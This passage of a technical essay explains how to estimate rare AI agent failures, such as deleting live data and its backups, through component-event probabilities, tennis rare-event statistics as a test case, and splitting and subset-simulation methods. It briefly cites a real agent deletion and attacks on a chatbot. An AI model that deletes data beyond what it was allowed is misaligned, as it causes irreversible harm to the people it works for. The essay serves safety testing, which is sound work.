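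Recovery may not transfer either, because an agent can correct a wrong total or a malformed request several steps later but cannot restore data once the data and every backup are gone. In the recovery model, $r$ is then zero. The available logs contain little evidence about such cases. None of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* changed a shared or third-party system, and the services in APIFlow-Bench are simulations.

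The rarity of dangerous failures also makes it hard to estimate how their steps depend on each other. A benchmark in which agents fail 5% of the time contains enough failures to estimate a correlation, but most of those failures presumably come from common difficulties, such as ambiguous instructions or unfamiliar tools. The conditions that lead an agent to erase live data could be quite different, and too rare to affect the benchmark's correlation.

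Testers should therefore look for dependence between the component events of the harm itself. Suppose that wide permissions (A) and a delete command (B) each occur in 1% of 10,000 runs. If A and B are independent, about one of the 100 runs with A should also have B. If ten do, the probability of B given A is about 10%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester can then repeat the tasks from those 100 runs, some with wide permissions and some without, to find out whether the permissions themselves make the delete command more likely or certain tasks tend to involve both. The final event, a missing backup (C), is harder to study this way, because ten runs with both A and B are too few to usefully estimate how often C follows.

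## A test case with known answers: points and rare results in tennis

An analyst who calculates the rate of an agent's deletions from component events usually cannot check the answer, because counting the deletions directly would take too many runs. In professional tennis, an analyst can check the same kind of calculation, with points as the component events and a rare result as the end-to-end failure. A match contains a hundred points or more, public records show who won each one, and exact rules determine how the points add up to a result. Some results are very rare, such as a set in which one player wins every point, but decades of records show how often they have happened.

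### From points to games

Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match" Double Delight Watching a Grand Slam Tennis Match*, set out the current rules. One player serves for the whole game, which is usually an advantage. The first player to have at least four points and a lead of at least two wins the game. The first three points are called 15, 30 and 40, so a server who loses the first three is at 0–40. A score of three points each is called deuce. A server who wins the game "holds serve".

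The players serve alternate games, and the first to win six games, again with a lead of at least two, takes the set. At 6–6 they play a tie-break, a single longer game in which both serve. Most matches are the best of three sets, but men play the best of five at the four Grand Slam tournaments (the Australian Open, the French Open, Wimbledon and the US Open).

Suppose that the server wins each point with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $q = 1-p$. The server can win the game after losing no points, one point or two, or can win from deuce. If $D$ is the chance of winning from deuce, the server either wins the next two points or splits them and returns to deuce, so $D = p^2 + 2pqD$ and therefore $D = p^2/(1-2pq)$. Adding the four routes gives

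$$P(\text{hold}) = p^4 + 4p^4q + 10p^4q^2 + 20p^3q^3D = p^4\left(15-4p-\frac{10p^2}{1-2p(1-p)}\right).$$

At $p = 0.65$, a typical rate for professional men, the four routes contribute about 18%, 25%, 22% and 18%, for a total of 83%.

*Probability of Winning at Tennis I. Theory and Data* (Newton and Keller, 2005) compared this formula with the records of the semifinalists at two Grand Slam tournaments in 2002. The typical difference between a player's predicted and actual rate of holding serve was two percentage points. The largest was seven, for a player with only 57 service games, few enough that chance alone would often produce a difference of five. This is more a check of the formula than a forecast, because the paper took each player's $p$ from the same matches.

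The fit is slightly worse for whole matches. Mohammadi (2026), in *First Server's Effect on the Expected Number of Games in Tennis*, tested the assumption of a constant $p$ on about 30,000 matches from each of the men's and women's tours. Men's matches lasted an average of 0.8 games longer than predicted, and women's 0.9 games longer, mainly because of matches between players of similar strength.

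### Real dependence and pseudodependence

Klaassen and Magnus ran the best-known test of independence in *Are points in tennis independent and identically distributed?* (2001), analysing over 86,000 points from 481 Wimbledon matches. They found that winning a point slightly raised a player's chance of winning the next, and that servers did slightly worse on important points. The effects were statistically significant but small enough that Klaassen and Magnus considered independence a good approximation for many purposes.

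Before reaching that conclusion, they had to deal with what they call pseudodependence, an apparent link between points that comes from pooling players of different quality. Cross and Pollard (2011), in *Grand Slam men's singles tennis 1995-2009*, report that match winners hold serve in about nine games out of ten, compared with about seven in ten for losers. If every game were independent at those rates, a player in the pooled data who had just held serve would hold the next service game 81% of the time, and a player who had just lost serve would hold the next 75% of the time. This difference arises only because holding serve is a sign of the better player, much as an agent's error is often a sign of a hard task. Some of the difference between winners and losers is also luck, because the match result determines which group a player is in.

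A more careful analysis compares players with themselves. Tennis Abstract's *What If Jannik Sinner Made More First Serves?* includes one such analysis, of men's matches at the US Open from 2019 to 2021. Servers won 63.6% of all points outside tie-breaks, but only 59.6% when they were one point from losing the game after deuce. The servers who reached that score won 61.4% of comparable points over the whole match. So more than half of the apparent drop came from which servers reached that score and which side of the court they were serving to.

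Players also differ in how far their points depart from independence. *Are Top ATP Players Non-IID?* compares the number of service games the top 50 men won with the number expected from their rates of winning points if points were independent. Some big servers, including John Isner, won more games than expected, perhaps because they save their best serves for important points. Federer, Nadal and Djokovic were among the closest to independence.

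### A bias in streak statistics

Comparing players with themselves introduces another bias, which works in the opposite direction. Miller and Sanjurjo described it in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018). Toss a fair coin three times and write down the share of heads among the tosses that immediately follow a head. Six of the eight possible sequences contain such a toss:

| Sequence | Share of heads after a head |
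|---|---|
| HHH | 1 |
| HHT | 1/2 |
| HTH | 0 |
| HTT | 0 |
| THH | 1 |
| THT | 0 |

The average of these shares is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Across the six sequences, eight tosses follow a head and four of them are heads, so the pooled share is 50%. The bias appears because averaging gives each sequence the same weight, while the heads that follow heads are concentrated in a few sequences. The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak.

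*Monte Carlo Tennis* (Newton and Aslam, 2006) cites a famous early finding that basketball players were no more likely to score after a hit than after a miss. Miller and Sanjurjo showed that, because of the bias, a player with no "hot hand" should have appeared to do worse after a run of hits, so equal rates were evidence that the hot hand was real. Correcting for the bias reversed the original conclusion.

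A related bias probably affects the US Open figures and may account for most of the apparent improvement in servers' results at 0–40. Servers won 66.1% of points at that score, 1.4 percentage points more than their match average for that side of the court, which could suggest that they concentrate harder when in trouble. However, a server can only reach 0–40 by losing a point on that side earlier in the game, and the match average includes that lost point. Each server plays roughly 55 points on that side in a match, so this alone makes the average about 1.1 percentage points too low.

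*Hot Racquet or Not?* (2020) found carry-over from up to three previous points in Grand Slam matches, with the most recent point mattering most. An analyst can check such a finding by shuffling each player's service points within a match many times and recalculating the statistic each time. Shuffling keeps the player's overall rate and the match length but removes any real effect of order, so the recalculated values show what to expect if points were independent. The same check works for errors within an agent's run if the steps are equally difficult.

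### The perfect set

To win a perfect set, a player must win 24 points in a row, 12 while serving and 12 while returning. If the player wins a point with probability $p$ on serve and $r$ on return, the chance of a perfect set is

$$P(\text{perfect set}) = (p\,r)^{12}.$$

The average male player wins about 64.5% of points on serve, so against an equal he wins 35.5% on return. His chance of winning 12 points on serve and 12 on return without losing any is $(0.645 \times 0.355)^{12}$, or about 2 in 100 million. A player who wins 75% on serve and 50% on return has a chance about 370 times larger, roughly 1 in 129,000.

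The twelfth power also magnifies small errors in the rates. Adding one percentage point to both of the average man's rates multiplies the result by about 1.7. If an analyst estimates the rates from too few points, they will tend to overestimate the chance of a perfect set, because players who were lucky in the sample raise the total more than unlucky players lower it. If all players were identical and the analyst estimated each one's rates from 100 points on serve and 100 on return, the average estimate would be about four times too high.

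Ignoring real differences between players has the opposite effect. Suppose 99% of sets are between average men and the other 1% are mismatches in which one player has the rates of 75% and 50%. As with the neglected accounts, the mismatches have little effect on common results but account for most of the rarest ones.

| Points the stronger player wins in a row at the start of a set | If every set is between average men | If 1% of sets are mismatches | Ratio |
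|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 364 | 1 in 343 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1 in 132,000 | 1 in 88,000 | 1.5 |
| 24 (a perfect set) | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 10 million | 4.7 |

An analyst who tested the simple model on runs of eight points would find an error of only 6%. Recalculating with the new average rates would not help much either, because the mismatches barely change the averages. It would raise the estimate for the perfect set by only 7%.

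The records also suggest that perfect sets come mostly from mismatches. Of the 12 recorded in singles from 2013 to 2024, 11 occurred in qualifying rounds, mostly for minor tournaments, where a good professional can meet a very weak opponent. One 55-year-old man lost two of these matches.

Carry-over between points has a similar effect. Newton and Aslam simulated matches in which winning a point raised a player's chance of winning the next one on serve. Even fairly strong effects barely changed the chances of winning a game, set or match, but these are common results, and carry-over can change the chance of a rare one much more. Suppose the server wins 64.5% of first points in a game, 66.5% of points after winning the previous one and 60.9% after losing it. The chance of holding serve falls only from 82.1% to 80.6%, while the chance of a perfect set more than triples, because nearly every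 point in it follows a point that the same player won.

The only perfect set in the main draw of a Grand Slam tournament suggests that a player's rates can also change within a match. Yaroslava Shvedova won all 24 points of the first set against Sara Errani at Wimbledon in 2012, then won the second set by only 6–4. *Immaculate Shvedova unlocks historic Golden Set feat* (Macpherson, 2020) reports that she had also won the first 23 points of a match in 2006, before losing the next two sets 6–0. These matches are memorable exceptions, so they are weak evidence of how often form changes so sharply. But a single average for each match would hide such changes, which could greatly affect the rate of perfect sets.

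### Predicted and actual intervals

*Rare events in tennis* (O'Donoghue, 2013) used the share of points won at the 2012 Grand Slam tournaments to calculate how often several rare results should happen. These included the perfect set and a final set that reaches 68–68, as John Isner and Nicolas Mahut's did at Wimbledon in 2010 before Isner won it 70–68. At the time, three of the four tournaments had no tie-break in the final set, so a final set could continue indefinitely. The table compares the intervals O'Donoghue calculated with the record since 1968, when professionals were first allowed to enter. The record for 68–68 stops at 2018 because tournaments then began to introduce final-set tie-breaks.

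| Result at a Grand Slam tournament | Predicted interval | Expected number since 1968 | Actual number | Expected number from 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect set, women | 82 years | 0.71 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Perfect set, men | 214 years | 0.27 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 68–68 final set, women | 2,831 years | 0.02 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 68–68 final set, men | 240 years | 0.21 | 1 | 0.03 |

The predictions add up to 1.2 such results and two occurred, but this agreement is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, because O'Donoghue chose these results after they had recently happened. If 100 kinds of remarkable result each occur once in 200 years on average, one of them will occur about every two years, and a researcher who then calculates its probability will always find that it was very unlikely.

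A cleaner test excludes the events that prompted the research. The predictions for 2013 to 2025 add up to only 0.25 results, and none occurred. The chance of seeing none was 78% if the predictions were right, and higher still if they were ten times too high. O'Donoghue also predicted a men's tie-break of at least 40 points once every 38 years. Players had used tie-breaks for about 40 years by then without one that long at a Grand Slam, although two had reached 38 points. This is also consistent with the prediction, but it is weak support because it had roughly a one-in-three chance of happening even if the prediction was right.

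The predicted intervals still show how strongly the spread of ability affects the frequency of rare results. Men play nearly 1,900 Grand Slam sets a year. If every set were between two average players of equal ability, a perfect set would occur about once in 13,000 years. O'Donoghue's interval of 214 years is about 60 times shorter, presumably because the calculation allows for uneven matches. Perfect sets should be more frequent among women, partly because their serves are less dominant, which makes it easier to win a long run of points across both service and return games. If women win 56% of points on serve, a perfect set between equal players is 2.4 times as likely as for men. The same difference makes very long sets less likely for women.

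Thomas (2011), in *Anyone for tennis (and tennis and tennis...)?*, shows how sensitive the very long set is to the rate of points won on serve. The calculation treats the Isner–Mahut set as 136 consecutive holds of serve:

$$P(\text{136 holds}) = P(\text{hold})^{136}.$$

Once the final set has begun, the chance is 1 in 55,000 if both players win 72% of their service points, about 1 in 1,000 at 75%, and 1 in 80 at 78%. An estimate of 75% based on 1,000 service points would have a 95% margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, which covers almost this entire range. Thomas also warns against using the rates from the match itself, because they include the extraordinary set that the calculation is supposed to explain. An incident investigator would make the same mistake by estimating an agent's error rates from the run that caused an accident.

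### Comebacks in sets and games

Comebacks are common enough to provide a stronger test. *An Analysis of Ten Years of the Four Grand Slam Men's Singles* (Pollard, Cross and Meyer, 2006) lists the order in which the eventual winner won and lost sets in 4,883 matches from 1995 to 2004. If each player's chance of winning a set stays constant within a match, a player who wins by three sets to one should be equally likely to have lost the first, second or third set. This is true even if the players' chances differ from match to match, so pseudodependence cannot affect the result.

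If the three orders were equally likely, each would have occurred about 533 times in the 1,599 such matches. The winner lost the first set in 609, the second in 487 and the third in 503. Under equal likelihood, the probability of differences this large is less than 1 in 3,000. In five-set matches, the winner came back from losing the first two sets 188 times, compared with the 159 expected if the six possible orders were equally likely. Pollard and colleagues also fitted a model with two types of match, one closer than the other, which predicted 542 matches with only the first set lost and 153 comebacks from two sets down.

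They conclude that the better player can play better when he needs to. Their final model adds 3.5 percentage points to the better player's chance of winning a set when he is behind or has just won one, and 11 points for the rest of the match once he has lost two sets in a row. It fits the ten years very well, but they chose its features after seeing which orders were too common. They checked it on the two halves of the same decade, using values they had fitted to the whole, so this was not an independent test. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the scores whether the better player improved or the weaker one got worse.

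Although this dependence is easy to detect, it made comebacks from two sets down only about 20% more common. A comeback depends on just five sets, so the dependence has few chances to compound. It has more chances in a perfect set, which depends on 24 points.

Tennis Abstract's *Erasing Love-40 Three Times In a Row* tests a rarer comeback, in which a server loses the first three points but recovers to deuce in three service games in a row, as Daniil Medvedev did in 2023. If the server wins 65% of points, a single recovery should happen in $0.35^3 \times 0.65^3$, or 1.2%, of service games. The actual rate in about 18,000 matches on the main men's tour was also 1.2%.

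The analysis predicted three recoveries in a row about once every 10 to 12 seasons. Tennis Abstract then found 10 or 11 cases in about 86,400 matches at all levels, which implies one every three or four years. The match that prompted the search was not in the data, which ended in 2019, so it did not inflate the count.

Rounding explains some of this threefold gap. The prediction used a recovery rate of 1%, which makes the chance of three in a row one in a million. A rate of 1.2% makes it about 1.7 in a million, which shortens the predicted interval to six or seven years and leaves a roughly twofold gap. With so few cases, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. Ten of the cases came from lower-level tournaments, where players' abilities may vary more.

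The remaining case was the only one on the main tour, and it may not have happened. Betting sites supplied some of the early data and recorded some scores only approximately. In all three games, the server supposedly won the next five points. A few false records hardly affect a rate of 1.2%, but they could account for every recorded case of an event that occurs once in many thousands of matches. Anyone counting rare agent failures should likewise inspect each one by hand.

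### Designing a fair test

To test the method properly, an analyst has to make the predictions before seeing the results. The data for this exist. *A multidimensional momentum chain model for tennis matches based on difference equations* uses public point-by-point records of nearly 6,870 matches between 2011 and 2023, and the love–40 analysis used a much larger dataset. The analyst could fit the model to points from 2011 to 2015 and then predict the rare results of 2016 to 2019.

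The first step is to choose which results to predict. The list should follow a rule, such as "runs of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 points", so that no result is included because somebody remembers it. The results must also be common enough to count. Detecting a prediction that is too low by a factor of two takes about ten occurrences, because if a prediction of 5 is correct, the chance of seeing 10 or more is only 3%. It would take centuries of Grand Slam tournaments to see ten perfect sets, but runs of 16 points that start anywhere in a match should occur roughly 100 times in 86,000 matches, even if every player is average.

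Next, the analyst estimates each player's rates from the earlier years only, and moves the estimates for players with few recorded points towards the average to avoid the fourfold exaggeration described above. For a simple prediction of a match, the analyst can take the tour's average percentage of points won on serve, add the server's advantage over that average, and subtract the opponent's advantage over the average on return. If the average is 64.5%, a server who usually wins 70% should win 65.5% against an opponent who wins 40% on return instead of the usual 35.5%.

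Each result is worth predicting with several models. The first could give every player the average rates, the second could use each player's own rates and treat points as independent, and the third could also let form vary between and within matches. If the second predicts much better than the first, the first model's main problem was ignoring differences between players. If the third predicts better still, that is evidence of dependence between points that players' average rates don't capture.

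The score must reward accuracy about rare results. The most familiar score for probability forecasts, the average squared error, hardly does. For an event with a chance of 1 in 100,000, a forecaster who says it is impossible has an expected squared error only one ten-billionth larger than someone who gives the correct probability. A logarithmic score is better. If a model predicts $\mu$ occurrences of a rare result and $k$ happen, its score is

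$$k \ln \mu - \mu,$$

leaving out a term that is the same for every model. Suppose that one model predicts two occurrences and another predicts five. If six happen, the second model scores 2.5 more, which means that the result was about 12 times as likely under its prediction. If only two happen, the first model scores 1.2 more. A model that predicts zero gets a score of minus infinity as soon as the result occurs.

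The analyst should report the ratio of actual to predicted counts for each length of run. If the ratio is 1.0 at 8 points, 1.3 at 12 and 2 at 16, the model is probably even further off at 24, despite being accurate for common results. A ratio that stays close to 1 at every length is encouraging, but it is direct evidence of the model's accuracy only for lengths that occurred often enough to count.

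### Which lessons apply to agents

The arithmetic of rare results applies to agents as well as players, so an analyst needs rates for different kinds of task, and enough data on each to avoid mistaking chance results for real risk. As in tennis, the analyst also needs to be careful with events that researchers study because they happened. The PocketOS deletion is a good reason to estimate the rate of such deletions, but the analyst should not count it in the estimate as if it came from a random sample of runs.

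Tennis avoids two difficulties that agents pose for fault trees, because its rules fix every path to a result and each point has a clear winner.

Even in tennis, a rare result can have a cause that the model leaves out. In 2019, a player at a minor tournament in Doha lost all 48 points of a match. He had never played tennis before entering, and an associate had bet against him. No estimate based on professionals' points would have accounted for that possibility.

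Estimates can also become outdated when the system changes. Since 2022, every Grand Slam tournament has used a tie-break in the final set, so a score of 70–68 is no longer possible and O'Donoghue's interval for it is no longer useful. Tennis rarely changes its rules this much, but AI companies replace their models several times a year and change the tools and permissions around them even more often. No particular agent will have decades of results under stable conditions.

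A developer can still test the method on the agent itself, using a failure that is rare but frequent enough to count. Suppose the agent overwrites a file it should have kept in about one run in 1,000, and that this also requires several component events. The developer can estimate the failure rate from component events in one set of runs, then count the failures in 10,000 new runs, where about ten should occur. If the estimate is several times too low, the developer has good reason to distrust the method for a deletion that happens once in a million runs.

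## Sampling the path in stages with milestones and splitting

The chain rule allows for dependence between component events, but few test runs get far enough for testers to estimate its later conditional probabilities. Splitting addresses this shortage by saving the state of a run that has come part of the way to the failure and restarting many runs from there.

The restarts begin from situations that the agent reached, so they preserve the conditions that made the earlier events likely. If half of the runs that obtain wide permissions are in neglected accounts, about half of the restarts will be too, and the next measured rate will reflect that even if the tester does not know that neglected accounts exist.

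Engineers use a method closely related to splitting, called subset simulation. According to Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate the chance that an earthquake makes a tall building or bridge fail. Zuev explains the idea with a coin that must land heads many times in a row. The chance of twenty heads in twenty tosses is about one in a million, but a sequence that has started with nineteen heads needs only one more. We can therefore estimate twenty chances of about one half and multiply them, instead of estimating the one-in-a-million chance directly.

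### Saving and restarting runs

A milestone is a checkpoint that marks partial progress through a run. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, sets out a version of splitting with fixed milestones, for wireless networks that fail to recover from long delays. For an agent, the steps are:

1. Choose a sequence of milestones that ends with the end-to-end failure.
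2. Start $N$ runs from the beginning and continue each until it reaches the first milestone or ends. Save the state of every run that reaches it.
3. Draw $N$ starting points at random from the saved states, allowing repeats. Continue each with fresh randomness until it reaches the next milestone or ends, and save the states of the successful ones.
4. Repeat step 3 until the last milestone.
5. Multiply the fractions of runs that succeeded at each stage.

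If $S_k$ runs succeed at stage $k$ of $m$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{S_k}{N}.$$

*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that this product is unbiased if the milestones are fixed, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

A saved state has to contain everything that can affect the rest of the run, including the conversation so far, the files and databases, and any remaining limits on time or messages. A tester cannot rewind a live service, so the agent has to work in a sandbox or with simulated tools. The model's output also has to be random, because if the model always produces the most likely next fragment of text and its tools respond identically, every copy will repeat the original run.

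Fixed milestones are easy to interpret, but a difficult stage may stop every run. López suggests continuing at each stage until enough runs have succeeded, which introduces a minor bias. If the tester has a numerical progress score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, they can instead use the results to set the levels. In the version Zuev describes, the tester sets each new level so that the highest-scoring 10% of the current sample pass it. If the tester needs $j$ levels, and $n_F$ of the $N$ samples at the last level are failures, the estimate is $0.1^j \times n_F/N$.

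In subset simulation, choosing the levels this way causes a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes this bias as negligible compared with the random error. For random paths, such as an agent's runs, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that adaptive levels need not cause any bias, whatever the progress score or the number of runs.

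The proof requires ties to be handled correctly. Bréhier and colleagues tried a version that discarded a fixed number of runs in each round, even when more were tied for last place. For an event with a probability of 1.2 in 10 billion, its average estimate was 86 times too low. The correct version discards all the tied runs and counts them in the fraction. An agent's progress score is often a whole number, such as the number of milestones reached, so ties will be common.

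### Six stages of one in ten

Suppose that the path to a deletion has six stages and that one run in ten gets through each. A tester who makes 1,000 restarts per stage will see about 100 successes each time, and the product will be about one in a million. If the stage estimates are independent, the exact relative standard error of the product is

$$\sqrt{\prod_{k=1}^{m}\left(1+\frac{1-p_k}{p_k N}\right)-1}.$$

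The fraction inside the brackets is the square of one stage's relative error, here 0.009. The result is $\sqrt{1.009^6-1}$, or about 23%. Direct counting would need about 18 million runs for the same precision, while splitting needed 6,000 partial runs. Some partial runs are long, because a restart that misses the next milestone has to continue until the run ends, but together they take no more compute than 6,000 full runs.

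The saving depends on dividing the path into stages of moderate difficulty. The table compares different ways of dividing the same 6,000 runs.

| Stages | Success rate at each stage | Runs per stage | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct counting) | 1 in a million | 6,000 | 1,291% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 39.5% |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 23.5% |
| 12 | about 1 in 3 | 500 | 23.1% |

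With two stages, the tester would expect only three successes at each. About one time in ten, at least one stage would have no successes, making the whole estimate zero. Going from six stages to twelve would barely improve the estimate.

López uses a simpler formula that adds the stages' squared errors instead of multiplying. For six stages with 1,000 restarts each, it gives 23.2%, which is close enough to the exact error. With only 20 restarts per stage, it gives 164%, while the exact error is 288%.

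### Runs that descend from a few ancestors

Both formulas assume that the stage estimates are independent, but every stage starts from the survivors of the one before. Suppose that the rate of one in ten holds for ordinary accounts, and that 1% of the runs that reach the first milestone are in neglected accounts, where each of the five remaining stages succeeds half the time. The true rate is then

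$$0.1 \times \left(0.01 \times 0.5^5 + 0.99 \times 0.1^5\right) \approx 0.000032,$$

or 32 deletions per million runs, nearly all of them in neglected accounts. The first stage produces about 100 saved states, and on average one of these is in a neglected account. But there is a 37% chance that none is. In that case the tester will estimate about one deletion per million runs, which is 32 times too low, and the formula will still give an error of about 23%.

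If exactly one saved state is in a neglected account, its descendants make up about 1% of the restarts at the second stage, 5% at the third, 20% at the fourth, and 97% of the final failures. The estimate is then about right, but it depends on just one of the original 1,000 runs, and two such states would have made it almost twice as high. The formula gives an error of 18% for these stage rates, but the real error is about 100%.

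Bréhier and colleagues show a case in which all 20 final runs descend from two ancestors. They simulated a particle that could move from one region to another by two routes, and they repeated the whole splitting procedure millions of times. In one setting, the probability of the crossing was about 1.7 in a billion. When they used the particle's horizontal position as the progress score, about 98% of the successful repetitions found only one of the routes, and their estimates averaged 0.55 in a billion. Fewer than one in 1,000 found only the other route, with estimates averaging 2,300 in a billion. The procedure was right on average, but someone who repeated it a few dozen times would probably have got consistent answers of about a third of the true value, a problem specialists call "apparent bias".

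A tester should therefore repeat the whole procedure from the first stage and calculate the error from the spread of the final estimates. Ten repetitions of the neglected-accounts example would probably include three or four estimates near one per million and several at 30 or more, which would reveal the problem. Reporting how many different first-stage runs the final failures descend from also helps. If there are only two or three, the first stage needs more runs.

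Subset simulation has the same weakness when a system can fail in several ways. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) addresses it by choosing intermediate levels that preserve samples in several directions. When testing an agent, a tester could reserve some restarts for each kind of account or route, and give those runs less weight in the final estimate to compensate.

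### A direct test on agents

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates from milestones with the results of full runs. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed the milestone method for estimating how often a model succeeds at very difficult tasks, including dangerous ones. The ten test tasks had between two and eight milestones. In the scavenger hunt task, for example, the agent had to solve a puzzle in each folder to find the next. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four.

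For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 attempts at every milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from randomly chosen transcripts in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. The researchers then graded the full runs in two ways. When a run had to include every intermediate answer, correct and in order, to succeed, the measured success rate was inside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and all seven estimates were too low.

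| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, only the final answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Agent script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

The cause is that agents can skip milestones. In 33 of the 100 scavenger hunt runs, the agent reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. An agent may do the steps in a different order, guess an intermediate result or find a method the tester did not foresee. In one calculation, the milestone required a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

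For a dangerous behaviour, the total probability has two parts:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure through every milestone}) + P(\text{failure by another route}).$$

The milestone method estimates only the first part, so it underestimates the rate, as a fault tree with unlisted paths does. Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating because a developer could release an agent whose failure rate is well above the acceptable limit.

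The rates from full runs also have chance errors, and for two of the seven tasks outside the interval, the gap is small enough to be chance. Under strict grading, the only task outside the interval was the agent script, where the measured rate of 1% comes from one success in 100 runs. Even if the estimate of 0.1% was right, there was about a 10% chance of at least one success in that many runs. But the gaps in the scavenger hunt and the freon task are too large to be chance.

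Success was also common on most of the tasks, with at least a quarter of the runs producing the right final answer in nine of the ten. The exception was the agent script, in which the agent had to modify a small program, run it and modify it again. Its estimate was 30 times too low, the largest proportional error of the ten, but one task is not enough to show how the error grows as successes become rarer. Shortcuts could easily matter more for rare failures. A shortcut that occurs in one run in 100,000 hardly changes a rate of 50%, but it raises a rate of one in a million to eleven in a million.

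Højmark and colleagues also show that $N$ attempts per milestone give a smaller chance error than $N$ full runs. Their proof uses the approximation that adds the stages' squared errors, but the conclusion also holds for the exact formula. Multiplied out, the exact formula has the same terms as the formula for direct counting, but it divides some of them by $N^2$ or a higher power instead of by $N$.

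A tester can remove the bias from skipped milestones by counting any run that reaches the end-to-end failure as having passed every remaining milestone. Bréhier and colleagues include this rule in their definition of a progress score, which must place every failure above the highest level. If an agent deletes the data by an unforeseen route just after the second milestone, that run counts as having passed the third milestone and all later ones. The tester therefore has to check for the failure in the partial runs at every stage, not only the last.

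This correction makes the estimate right on average, but the tester may still miss the shortcut. If the shortcut causes one deletion in 100,000 runs and starts before the first milestone, a first stage of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of including it. The other 99% of the time, the tester will get an estimate near one in a million when the true rate is eleven times higher.

### When the input is random

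Splitting works only if the outcome still depends on chance after the restart. The agent in an earlier example always deletes the data on one task in a million and never on the rest. If a tester restarts that agent a thousand times halfway through an ordinary task, all thousand runs will end safely. To estimate its failure rate, the tester has to vary the tasks.

Subset simulation can do this by making small random changes to inputs that have passed the current level. It discards any changed input that falls below the level. It also rejects some changes that lead to unlikely inputs, so that the sample keeps the proportions of the original distribution. Three recent methods adapt this idea to language models: GA-AMLS (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*), RareTrap (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*), and SCARCE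 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *SCARCE*).

| Method | What is random | Progress score | Comparison used as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | The input text; the model always chooses its most likely next token (a word or part of one) | How close a chosen token is to being the model's first choice | Over four billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text |
| RareTrap | The prompt, built from random numbers | How long or repetitive the response is | Direct counting in four configurations |
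| SCARCE | Changes to images of digits, or attacks on a chatbot | Closeness to known failures in a model's internal representation | A million changes per image, or the attacks' observed success rate scaled down |

Parulekar and Liu gave GA-AMLS the most demanding test, using target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. This was possible because the models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS was more accurate than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more heavily, the earlier method scored better because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS varies a model's internal activations instead of its text, drawing them from a fitted statistical distribution. Some of its worst underestimates occurred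 where that distribution did not match the activations real inputs produce. The comparison is also noisy for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in four billion inputs.

RareTrap needs only a model's responses, so it can be used on commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the adaptive levels were response lengths of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. After 3,700 queries, the estimated chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was about 1 in 3,000. The same number of direct queries would have produced only one or two such responses.

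In each of the four comparisons with direct counting, the average of five RareTrap estimates was inside the direct count's 95% interval. But the behaviour was never very rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, it was common enough to count directly in the first 200 queries, and the lowest estimate for any model was about 1 in 4,300. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in the comparisons, and they acknowledge that RareTrap does not correct for ties, which arise whenever different prompts produce responses of the same length.

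SCARCE learns its progress score from labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour. For the digits, random changes caused a misclassification 0.4% of the time on average. SCARCE's mean error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional subset simulation, which overestimated the rate by a factor of 2.4 because its levels were badly chosen for the problem.

The test on attacks is harder to interpret. Attacks on a Llama model succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so Wang and colleagues calculated rarer rates by multiplying these by an assumed share of users who are attackers, such as one in 1,000. SCARCE's estimates differed from the resulting reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by 27.9%, so the comparison cannot confirm an accuracy of 2.6%. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until the researchers recalibrated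 SCARCE with labelled examples of that style.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, even if the tester stops early, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence. This limits only overestimates, so a method that always estimated zero would satisfy it. A developer who wants to claim that a failure is rare needs a limit on underestimates.

None of the three studies tested an agent that uses tools over many steps. Højmark and colleagues did, but mostly on tasks with common outcomes. To show that staged sampling can accurately estimate the rate of an agent's one-in-a-million failure, researchers would need a case where they can also count the failures directly.

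### Choosing a progress score

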